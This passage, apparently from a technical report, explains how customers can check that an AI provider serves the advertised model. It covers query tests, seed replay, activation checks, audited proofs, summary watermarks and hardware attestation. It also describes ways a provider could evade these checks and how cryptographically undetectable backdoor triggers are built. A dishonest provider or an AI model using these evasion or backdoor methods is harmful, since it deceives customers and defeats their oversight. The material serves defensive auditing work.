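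$$n > \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-qp)} \approx \frac{3}{qp} \quad \text{for } c = 95\%.$$

At the average rate of 7.01%, the firm needs 42 photographs when $q = 1$ and 426 when $q = 0.1$. To find a fine-tuned last layer, which changes 0.24% of labels, it needs 1,247 when $q = 1$ and nearly 12,500 when $q = 0.1$. The count grows as $1/q$ and doesn't depend on how much traffic the provider handles. *IMMACULATE* uses the same arithmetic for language models. If a check detects 1% of altered answers and never flags an unaltered one, about 3,000 queries give a 95% chance of exposing a provider that alters a tenth of its answers.

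A provider that chooses the model at random for each query also risks detection. If the two models label a photograph differently and the firm sends it repeatedly, the firm will eventually receive both labels, which a deterministic classifier shouldn't produce. The provider can avoid this by using a hash of the image to choose the model, so that identical photographs always go to the same one. The formula still holds for different photographs.

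Tests for language models compare frequencies, so they follow a different rule. Rearranging the mixture formula gives

$$P' - P = q\,(P_{\text{alt}} - P),$$

where $P$ is the original's distribution of answers, $P_{\text{alt}}$ the altered model's and $P'$ the mixture's. Any frequency that would shift by $\delta$ under full replacement therefore shifts by only $q\delta$. Meanwhile, a frequency measured over $n$ answers fluctuates by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation for a single answer. The customer can detect the shift only if it is some multiple $z$ of that fluctuation:

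$$q\delta > \frac{z\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n > \left(\frac{z\sigma}{q\delta}\right)^2 .$$

Halving $q$ now quadruples the number of queries. The table applies both rules to the earlier example of a model that names "blue" 80% of the time and an altered copy that names it 60% of the time. Both columns list the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of detection, and the color test allows a 5% false alarm rate.

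| Share altered | Photographs needed ($p$ = 7.01%) | Color requests needed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42 | 54 |
| 50% | 84 | 200 |
| 25% | 170 | 750 |
| 10% | 426 | 4,480 |
| 1% | about 4,270 | 434,500 |

The same rule applies to the two main tests for text. The distance in Model Equality Testing is proportional to $q^2$, so in the color example it falls from 0.08 under full replacement to 0.0008 at a 10% share. For the rank test, Zhu and colleagues estimate that detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many prompts, which matches the rule.

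### What the mixing experiments found

In Cai and colleagues' experiment with 8-bit copies of 70-billion-parameter Llama models, Model Equality Testing did no better than chance when the copy supplied only a fifth of the answers. Their conclusion that random substitution defeats such an audit holds at their sample size, but a customer with a larger budget could still detect it. Under the square rule, detecting a copy that supplies a fifth of the answers takes about 25 times as many answers as detecting full replacement. Cai and colleagues left smaller models out of the mixing experiment because the test flagged their 8-bit copies in fewer than 20% of trials even when the copy supplied every answer.

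The scores given earlier for the 4-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B, 0.392 for the rank test and 0.214 for Model Equality Testing, also limit how often each test can have detected the copy when it supplied only a small share of the answers. Each score is the area under Zhu and colleagues' curve of detection rate against the share of answers altered. A test that flags a fraction $\beta$ of mixtures at share $q$ should flag at least that fraction at every larger share, so the area is at least $(1-q)\beta$. At a 20% share, the rank test can therefore have caught at most 49% of cases and Model Equality Testing at most 27%, and the true figures are probably much lower.

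A third test in the same experiment used the same prompts and scores as the rank test but had an area of only 0.017. It pooled the scores from all prompts, whereas the rank test compares each answer only with local answers to the same prompt. Scores vary so much from prompt to prompt that pooling probably hid the difference between the models.

*KBF*, which asks models for numbers at the edge of what they remember, measured the smallest share of substituted traffic it could detect 95% of the time.

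| Advertised model and substitute | One round of queries | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, replaced by Kimi-K2 | 34% | 23% |
| Sonnet, replaced by GLM-5 | 75% | 55% |
| Gemini, replaced by Kimi-K2 | 35% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4, replaced by Kimi-K2 | 42% | 34% |

Under the square rule, doubling the number of queries with a second round should reduce the detectable share by a factor of about 1.4, to 24%, 53%, 25% and 30%. The measured values are close to these, whereas a $1/q$ rule would have halved the shares. These figures come from replaying stored answers, so they don't include changes in the services over time.

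### Counting odd answers

The square rule applies to tests that look for a shift in an average. A customer may need fewer queries if the substitute sometimes gives an answer that the claimed model would almost never give. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* calls such an answer a tell. If the original never produced tells, a single one would expose the provider, and the number of queries needed would grow as $1/q$, as it does for the classifier.

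In practice, the original model also produces a few tells. Let $a$ be the share of the original's answers that count as tells and $b$ the share for the substitute. Mixing in the substitute raises the rate of tells by about $q(b-a)$. When this increase is much larger than $a$, the number of queries needed grows roughly as $1/q$. When it is much smaller than $a$, the customer has to detect a small shift in a noisy rate, and the number grows roughly as $1/q^2$. With $b$ = 30%, the change between the two happens near $q$ = 0.3% if $a$ = 0.1%, and near $q$ = 20% if $a$ = 5%.

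The count also gives an estimate of how much traffic the provider altered. If a share $f$ of its answers are tells, then

$$\hat{q} = \frac{f-a}{b-a}.$$

For instance, if $a$ is 1%, $b$ is 31% and 7% of the provider's answers are tells, the estimate is 20%. A customer who doesn't know the substitute can set $b$ to 1, which gives a lower limit of about 6%. In tests on commercial models, the method detected a 30% mix in 85% of trials on average, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. Those results cover only pairs of models that an earlier trial had distinguished. A provider could also recognize the method's prompts, as discussed earlier.

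*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, counts odd answers to everyday prompts instead. The customer runs the claimed model locally and scores each answer by how much more surprising it is than that model's own text would be:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the negative log-probability of the token at position $t$, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance that the local model predicts for $s_t$. Honest providers use different sampling settings, which tend to shift the scores of all answers together. The method therefore first fits one temperature that brings the scores as close to zero on average as possible, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the provider if this count is higher than the local model's count under any of 16 to 19 honest configurations.

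The table shows how often 200 requests exposed the substitute when providers used their default settings. The claimed model is Qwen3.8-27B in the first four rows and Gemma-4-31B-it in the last.

| Substitute | 5% of answers | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another company's servers | 19% | 69% | 98% |
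| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The method wrongly flagged each of the 26 honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of audits, and an audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges. When TokenRhythm adapted the rank test and Model Equality Testing to tolerate the same honest variation, neither detected 10% mixing in any trial. These two tests might do better with more queries or a narrower definition of honest service.

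The fourth row is a serious exception. Qwen3.6-27B was detectable from one host and almost undetectable from another, and at a 10% share even 400 requests weren't enough to detect it. The host's settings apparently matter a great deal. *API-TAIL* also accepts 8-bit weights as honest, so a renter who was promised 16 bits can't use it to check for an 8-bit copy.

A provider that wants to save money gains little by altering only a small share of its answers. In the earlier invented example, a cloud vendor gained $25,000 a month by altering half its traffic, but at 10% it would gain only $5,000. *IMMACULATE* relies on this argument when it ignores providers that alter less than a tenth of their queries. However, a provider that wants to give a few harmful answers has no such financial reason to alter more.

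### Targeting a customer or a topic

Instead of choosing at random, a provider could serve the altered model only to small customers, who seldom run tests, or only when a prompt mentions a certain company. If $q(x)$ is zero for every query the verifier sends, the verifier receives answers with exactly the same distribution as an honest provider's. Any test then flags the provider at the test's false-positive rate, however many queries the verifier sends.

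The same reasoning limits what a verifier can achieve when it occasionally reaches the altered region. If each query has probability $\pi$ of landing where $q(x)$ is positive, then

$$\text{chance of flagging the provider} \le \alpha + n\pi,$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate and $n$ the number of queries. The provider's behavior can affect the verdict only if at least one query lands there, and the chance of that is at most $n\pi$. Suppose the provider alters answers about one company and 1 in 10,000 of the verifier's prompts mentions it. An audit with 250 prompts and a 5% false-positive rate would flag the provider at most 7.5% of the time.

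The verifier therefore needs prompts from real traffic, including the topics where a wrong answer would matter most, and it should test those topics separately. Suppose traffic divides equally into 50 topics and the provider alters every answer on one of them. If a test needs 100 prompts to detect full replacement, testing each topic separately takes 5,000 prompts. Testing all the traffic together takes about 250,000 under the square rule, because only 2% of the answers are altered. Fifty tests produce more false alarms than one, so the verifier must set a stricter threshold for each. Separate testing also helps only if the verifier's topics roughly match the provider's.

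An auditor needs many accounts to detect a provider that alters answers only for certain customers. Suppose a provider cheats 5% of its customers on every request and treats the others honestly. An auditor with one honestly treated account could send a million queries and learn nothing about how the provider treats other customers. With 59 accounts chosen at random from the provider's customers, the auditor would have a 95% chance of including at least one that is cheated. New accounts opened for an audit aren't a random sample, so the auditor would do better to recruit existing customers.

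The customer can solve part of the problem by checking answers afterward. It stores its real requests with the answers and settings, and later compares a random sample with the reference model. The provider had to answer before anyone chose the sample, so it couldn't treat the sampled requests differently. The traffic-sign firm can run stored photographs through its own copy of the classifier. The renter of a language model can use the rank test or *API-TAIL*, which need only one answer per prompt, but not Model Equality Testing, which needs repeated answers. The customer must be allowed to keep its users' data, and its records can't show how the provider treats other customers.

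### Backdoors with a secret trigger

A backdoor is the extreme case of targeting, where $q(x)$ is zero except on inputs that contain a trigger. The traffic-sign firm might find a crude trigger, such as a yellow sticker, by trying likely ones. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a provider can choose a trigger that no efficient tester will find.

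Their construction uses a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. The holder of the secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key. Divide an input into a message $w$, a bit $y$ that states the desired answer, and a space $\sigma$ for a signature. For an original model $h$ with two possible answers, $+1$ and $-1$, the backdoored model is

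$$\tilde{h}(w,y,\sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y), \\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker picks an answer, signs the message and writes the signature into the input. In a large image, this can require changing only a small part of the data.

By the theorem, an efficient tester with query access to both models can't find even one input on which they differ, except with negligible probability. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows at most polynomially with a security parameter, such as the length of the signature. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Secure signature schemes can be built from any one-way function. Like the cryptographic assumptions discussed earlier, this one is unproven but widely relied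 on.

The proof shows that a successful tester could be used to forge signatures. The two models can differ only on an input that contains a valid signature. If a tester could find such an input, a forger who knows only the public key could build $\tilde{h}$, let the tester query it, and read a valid signature off that input. Since forgery is infeasible, no such tester exists. The argument holds however the tester chooses its queries, so sensitive fingerprints fail here just as ordinary photographs do.

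Even a secret password would defeat a tester that can only send queries. Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler trigger that compares $n$ bits computed from the input with a random secret. Any given input matches with probability $2^{-n}$, so a trillion queries against a 128-bit secret would have about a $3 \times 10^{-27}$ chance of finding a match. The signature also prevents people who see the model's code or some triggered inputs from making new triggered inputs.

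The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from comparing the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who inspects the model may notice the signature check. The traffic-sign firm could compare the provider's weight file with its own copy if it had a reliable way to obtain the file. But the provider can add the signature check to the serving software and leave the weights untouched, so the firm would have to examine the software as well.

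### Later work on undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that remain hidden from a tester who can read all the weights. Later work has mostly tried to extend this stronger result. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 construction covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which isn't true of pre-trained models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers larger networks and language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this approach works only if honest models also contain scrambled circuits, and presents its own construction for deep networks with visible weights.

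These stronger backdoors matter most to a customer who let someone else train the model and has no clean copy. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the tester in that setting must decide from a model's description whether it is clean or backdoored. The traffic-sign firm has the easier task of checking whether two files are identical, which would detect any backdoor added to the weights.

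None of these papers overturns the result about query access. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies that result to image classifiers. One component extracts a hidden message and signature from the picture, and another replaces the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. The message and signature are easy to embed in a digital upload but harder to put on a road sign, because the camera has to recover them accurately from a distance.

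The firm may still catch the backdoor in use. If it stores the triggered photograph and later runs it through the original classifier, the two labels will differ. But if it checks only 1% of its stored photographs, it has a 1% chance of choosing that one. Adding random noise to every image before sending it may also break the signature. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging answers over noisy copies can neutralize small triggers under certain conditions, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that still works.

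### How much harm can a check rule out?

The earlier $3/n$ rule limits the share of answers that a tamper changes, and a limit on harm follows from it. Let $e(x)$ be the chance that the tamper produces a wrong answer to input $x$, and let $c(x)$ be the cost of that wrong answer. If no wrong answer costs more than $C$, then after $n$ correct labels on randomly chosen photographs, with 95% confidence,

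$$\text{average harm per query} = \mathbb{E}[c(x)\,e(x)] \le C\,\mathbb{E}[e(x)] < \frac{3C}{n}.$$

Suppose the firm's cars send 10 million photographs a month. If the firm checks 1,000 labels and finds them all correct, the tampering could still be causing up to 30,000 wrong labels a month, all of them on stop signs. To be confident of less than one wrong label a month, the firm would have to check 30 million photographs, three times as many as its cars send in a month.

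The firm can do better by checking the most dangerous cases separately. If 200,000 of the photographs show stop signs, and the firm checks a random 1,000 of those and finds every label correct, it can put the limit on wrong stop-sign labels at about 600 a month. For a language model, the limit also depends on the substitute. Passing *API-TAIL* with 200 requests is good evidence that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash isn't supplying 10% of the answers under the conditions tested, but almost no evidence that Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform isn't.

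These limits assume that future inputs will resemble the sample. An attacker with a secret trigger decides when to use it, and can wait months while the firm collects correct labels. Queries can't show that the harm from the first triggered input will be less than $C$.

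## What changes when the provider supplies evidence?

A provider can agree to supply evidence with an answer, such as the random numbers used to generate it, values from inside the model, a proof, a hidden mark in the text or a signed statement from its hardware. Each kind of evidence removes some assumptions that query-only checks need and adds others, often about a third party.

### Replaying an answer with the same random numbers

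The random numbers used to sample a language model's tokens come from a seed, a starting value that determines all of those numbers. A verifier who knows the seed can work out which token the reference model would have drawn. Karvonen and colleagues built DiFR on this idea in November 2025.

The open-source serving program vLLM draws a token by adding a random number to every token's score and picking the highest total:

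$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i ,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is the random number that the seed assigns to that token. The verifier runs the prompt and the provider's finished answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating text. At each position it finds the token $\hat t$ that should have won and measures how far the provider's token $t^*$ fell short:

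$$\text{score} = \min(z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*},\ \Delta_{\max}) .$$

The score is zero when the tokens match. The cap $\Delta_{\max}$ keeps a few freak values from dominating the average.

Suppose the reference totals are 5.30 for "blue", 5.29 for "red" and 2.50 for "green". An honest provider with a different chip might choose "red" because of a rounding difference and score 0.01. A provider whose altered model chooses "green" would score 2.80. Numerical noise mostly flips near-ties, so it adds little to the average. One changed token doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison, because the verifier always continues from the text the provider sent.

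A slightly altered model still outputs the expected token more than 95% of the time, so the verifier has to average over many tokens. With 300 tokens, DiFR distinguished a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B from honest setups with an AUC of 0.9993. When Karvonen and colleagues counted only thresholds with a false-positive rate below 1%, the AUC was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000. They drew these tokens at random from many answers, so a single 300-token answer may be harder to judge.

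DiFR also reportedly detects 8-bit copies within a few thousand tokens. The rank test uses about 3,000 tokens from 100 short answers and missed most 8-bit copies, so the seed seems to make the same amount of text more informative.

The seed also makes the test harder to evade. A simpler test measures only how unlikely the text is under the reference model. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B to 0.89, which made its text about as unlikely on average as the original model's. The simpler test then did little better than guessing, while DiFR remained accurate.

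To use DiFR on ordinary traffic, the customer needs the weights, the provider's sampling code and a way to set the seed for each request. It no longer needs secret test queries, because it can replay any stored answer. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common speedup in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject.

For a closed model, only the developer can run the replay. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes running it on a separate, isolated server. The server is meant to catch an intruder who smuggles a model's weights out inside its answers, but it would also flag faults and altered models, so it could help an honest provider discover an intruder. Customers would still have to take the provider's word for the results.

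### The spot check at temperature zero

At temperature zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the provider has no randomness to share. The verifier needs the weights but not the provider's cooperation.

Karvonen and colleagues tried this on five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores were close to those of 16-bit weights and SiliconFlow's were close to those of 8-bit weights, in line with what each company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the 16-bit reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A high score therefore shows a difference from the reference, but the cause may be harmless.

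A dishonest provider can pass this check by using the original model only for requests at temperature zero. It doesn't need a detector to identify them, because the temperature is part of the request.

### Sending values from inside the model

When two models choose the same token, the verifier cannot tell from the text which one ran. Their internal values still differ slightly, so a provider that sends some of these values gives the verifier much more evidence. In a second method, Activation-DiFR, the provider and the verifier generate the same random matrix $P$. The provider multiplies the model's internal values $a$ by $P$ and sends the short result, $f = Pa$. The verifier makes the same calculation with its own copy of the model and measures the distance between the two results. Two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.9997.

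That method requires the verifier to run the model. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2024) describes a protocol for customers who can't. It is designed for a marketplace where strangers rent out spare computing power, and the platform that runs the marketplace prepares the check.

The obvious check is to have the provider send the model's internal values for each prompt and use a classifier to decide whether they come from the right model. A provider can defeat this check by running the right model once, saving its values, and sending them again with every later answer while a cheaper model generates the answers. The classifier accepts the saved values because they did come from the right model.

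SVIP ties its check to the prompt, which prevents a provider from reusing internal values saved from another prompt. The platform trains a small network to predict a label from the model's internal values, and the customer computes the same label directly from the prompt. For example, the label could record which words from a fixed list appear in the prompt. Reused values would then produce the wrong label.

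The provider has another way to cheat. If it can compute the label too, it can search for a set of numbers that makes the network predict that label, without running any language model. This attack succeeded 99.9% of the time. SVIP therefore makes the label depend on a secret that the platform gives to the customer. The provider receives only an encoded version of the secret, which it feeds into its calculation. The customer accepts an answer if

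$$\| f(z) - y(x,s) \| < \eta ,$$

where $z$ is the list of numbers the provider sent, $f(z)$ the label predicted from it, $y(x,s)$ the label computed from prompt $x$ and secret $s$, and $\eta$ a tolerance that about 95% of honest answers meet.

In tests with five models of 13 to 70 billion parameters, the check wrongly rejected between 3.0% and 4.4% of honest answers. It accepted at most 2.4% of answers from six substitutes with no more than 7 billion parameters. These figures don't cover an 8-bit copy of the right model.

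The provider supplies evidence with every answer, so the customer needs no test queries and can count failures across its own traffic. When the requested model was Llama-3.1-70B, the check rejected 3.13% of answers from that model and 99.19% of answers from Llama-2-7B. At those rates, it would reject about 31 of 1,000 answers from an honest provider, and about 79 if the provider secretly used Llama-2-7B for 5% of them.

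A provider that collects enough examples under one secret can train a small network to make a cheap model's values resemble the right model's, so Sun and colleagues replace the secret every 400 to 600 prompts. The provider can also pose as a customer, collect secrets with their encoded versions, and learn to decode new ones. Assuming 200,000 secrets, Sun and colleagues estimate that the protocol can handle 80 to 120 million prompts before the platform must retrain it. By then, an attacker could decode 12% to 40% of new secrets, depending on the model. Retraining after 10,000 secrets, when the attack still recovered none, would reduce the limit to 4 to 6 million prompts.

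More basically, a provider could pass either check with an answer that another model wrote. SVIP's numbers depend on the prompt and the secret but not on the answer, so a provider could run each prompt through the right model and let a smaller one write the reply. Activation-DiFR covers the answer's tokens, but a provider can write the text with a cheaper model and then run it through the right one to get matching values. Karvonen and colleagues reply that this costs as much as honest service. By their figures, though, processing finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it, so a provider that keeps both models might still save money.

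### Proving a random sample of answers

Under *IMMACULATE*, published in February 2026, the provider proves how it produced an answer, but only when an auditor asks. The scheme targets an "α-dishonest" server, with the threshold $\alpha$ set at 10% of prompts. An audit works as follows:

1. Before the service opens, the provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model.
2. With every answer, it sends a hash of the scores from which the model made each choice. It keeps the scores for a limited time, which takes about a kilobyte per token even for the largest open models.
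3. The auditor sends a prompt as an ordinary customer, receives the answer and only then asks for a proof.
4. The provider reruns the prompt with the full-precision model inside a verifiable program. The program makes the model follow the same token choices and reports how far the recorded scores are from the recomputed ones. It also checks the answer and the token count against the record.
5. The auditor flags the answer if too many of the distances are large.

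The hash in step 2 stops the provider from rewriting its records after it learns of the audit. Checking the token count can also reveal over-billing.

An 8-bit copy can be detected because large distances are rare when the provider runs the promised model. For Llama-3-70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps with the promised 16-bit model, 1.7% with an 8-bit copy and 11% with the 8-billion-parameter model. At a strict threshold, an audit caught between 5.3% and 9.7% of the 8-bit copy's answers, depending on the type of question, and between 42% and 99% of the smaller model's.

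Low rates like these are enough if the auditor checks many answers. *IMMACULATE* suggests about 3,000 audits a day, with up to three flags allowed, and estimates the chance that an honest provider would exceed that limit on a given day at below one in 10 million. This estimate is an extrapolation, because the experiments covered only a few thousand requests and flagged no honest ones.

Suppose a provider alters 10% of its answers and an audit catches 1% of those. The provider would exceed the limit on about 35% of days, so its chance of escaping detection for a month is about two in a million. If it altered only 1% of its answers, it would exceed the limit on about 0.03% of days and would probably escape detection for years. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the assumption that small-scale cheating isn't worthwhile.

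Routine record-keeping slows the service by 0.3% to 1.0%. Producing a proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as producing the original answer, which is practical only because proofs are rare. Test queries must still look ordinary until the answer arrives.

*IMMACULATE* claims to need no trusted hardware, but its prototype produces the proofs inside TDX, a protected area of Intel processors. The auditor therefore has to trust Intel, though not the maker of the accelerator chips.

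A zero-knowledge proof would remove that dependence. It shows that an answer follows from weights the provider committed to earlier, without revealing those weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. These proofs may also establish less about the model behind an answer than customers expect, as Gong, Liu and Li argued in *Hollow-LLM Attack* (July 2026).

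The published hash commits the provider to one set of weights, but someone still has to confirm that they are the agreed ones. Only someone who has the files, such as the renter of an open-weight model, can do that.

### Marking the reasoning summary

Some services hide a model's reasoning but show a short summary of it. SUMMARK, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, places a hidden mark in that summary. An auditor uses a secret key to assign each model its own set of tokens, about 30% of the vocabulary, with limited overlap between sets. The auditor then trains a small add-on for each model that makes its summaries use those tokens more often. The provider turns on the add-on only while the model writes the summary, so the mark hardly affects the answer.

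To check a summary $s$ that supposedly comes from model $m$, the auditor counts the tokens that belong to that model's set and compares the count $C_m$ with genuine summaries of the same length:

$$Z_m = \frac{C_m(s) - \mu_m}{\sigma_m} ,$$

where $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation for genuine summaries. If these average 90 matching tokens with a standard deviation of 8, for example, a summary with 62 scores −3.5 and is probably not genuine.

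The auditor needs access to the models during setup but not during the check. SUMMARK can therefore cover closed models if the developer takes part, and the auditor can test any answer that comes with a summary. Zhang and colleagues tried it on four models with up to 7 billion parameters. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected at least 97.5% of substitutions on average in each of three subject areas, and 87.4% for the hardest pair of models. It detected 8-bit copies less consistently. On programming tasks, it detected 99.1% of them for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 3.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

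A summary that passes the test is little evidence that the claimed model wrote the accompanying answer, because a provider could have a cheap model write the answer and use the claimed model only for the few sentences of summary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that certifying the answer would require some link between it and the summary, or hardware attestation.

The provider must also run the add-on without being able to copy it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the auditor could host it or place it in a protected part of the provider's system, but they don't build either arrangement. They tested a provider that sees only marked summaries and trains another model to imitate them. For the most vulnerable pair of models, the auditor accepted 62.9% of the forgeries. Rewriting can cause the opposite error, a missed mark, because it replaces the marked tokens. After a rewrite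 that involved a second language, average detection on math problems fell to 79.0%, with a low of 57.4%.

### Signed statements from the hardware

The traffic-sign firm's file hash was of little use because the provider computed it. With attestation, a chip computes the hash instead. The chip contains a secret key from its manufacturer and a protected area that the machine's operator can't normally read or change. When a program starts there, the chip hashes it together with the files it loads. The customer sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number and the hash. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the one it expects. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old signed hash.

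If the hash covers both the weights and the serving software, attestation can rule out a backdoor that no query would ever find. For example, adding a hidden signature check to the software would change the hash, even if nobody had used the trigger yet. However, the firm must know what the correct software looks like, and the hash must also cover settings such as the system prompt. Even then, attestation only shows that the agreed program is running, and that program could still be unsafe.

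The evidence also has to cover the machine that answers the customer. A provider could keep one attested server running the unaltered model for inspections and use ordinary servers for everyone else. To rule this out, the customer's encrypted connection must end inside the protected area, with a key that appears in the signed statement. Every query on that connection then reaches the attested program, so recognizing tests doesn't help the provider.

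The customer now has to trust the manufacturer to design the protected area well, guard its signing keys and withdraw certificates from chips with known flaws. The customer also has to trust the physical security of a machine that may be in the adversary's building. If a provider could extract the key from a single chip, it could sign statements about programs that never ran. This risk matters more when the customer suspects the provider than when it fears an outside intruder.

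Attestation was still far from standard in early 2026. *IMMACULATE* reported that protected accelerators were limited to certain Nvidia products and made a language model about 20% slower on the H100 chip. Services that run on other chips, such as Google's TPUs or Amazon's Inferentia, would need an expensive redesign. Cai and colleagues consider attestation promising but dependent on providers' willingness to adopt it. Attestation may be easier for the traffic-sign firm than for the renter, because a 100-megabyte classifier can run in the protected area of an ordinary processor.

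### How the assumptions compare

| Method | What the provider supplies | Must tests look ordinary? | Ordinary queries covered | What the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries alone | Answers | Yes, unless the customer checks stored traffic | Those the customer samples | Its reference model or endpoint |
| DiFR at temperature zero | Answers | Yes, but the temperature gives them away | Only those at temperature zero | Its own copy of the weights |
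| DiFR with a shared seed | Control of the seed, and the sampling code | No | Any stored answer | Its own copy of the weights |
| SVIP | Compressed internal values with every answer | No | All, but only the processing of the prompt | The platform, and the secrecy of the customer's secret |
| *IMMACULATE* | A hash with every answer and a proof on request | Yes, until the answer arrives | A random sample | The auditor and, in the prototype, Intel |
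| SUMMARK | Marked reasoning summaries | No | All that come with a summary, but not the answer itself | The auditor, its key and the protected add-on |
| Attestation | A signed statement from the hardware | No | All, if the connection ends inside the protected area | The chip's manufacturer and the machine's physical security |
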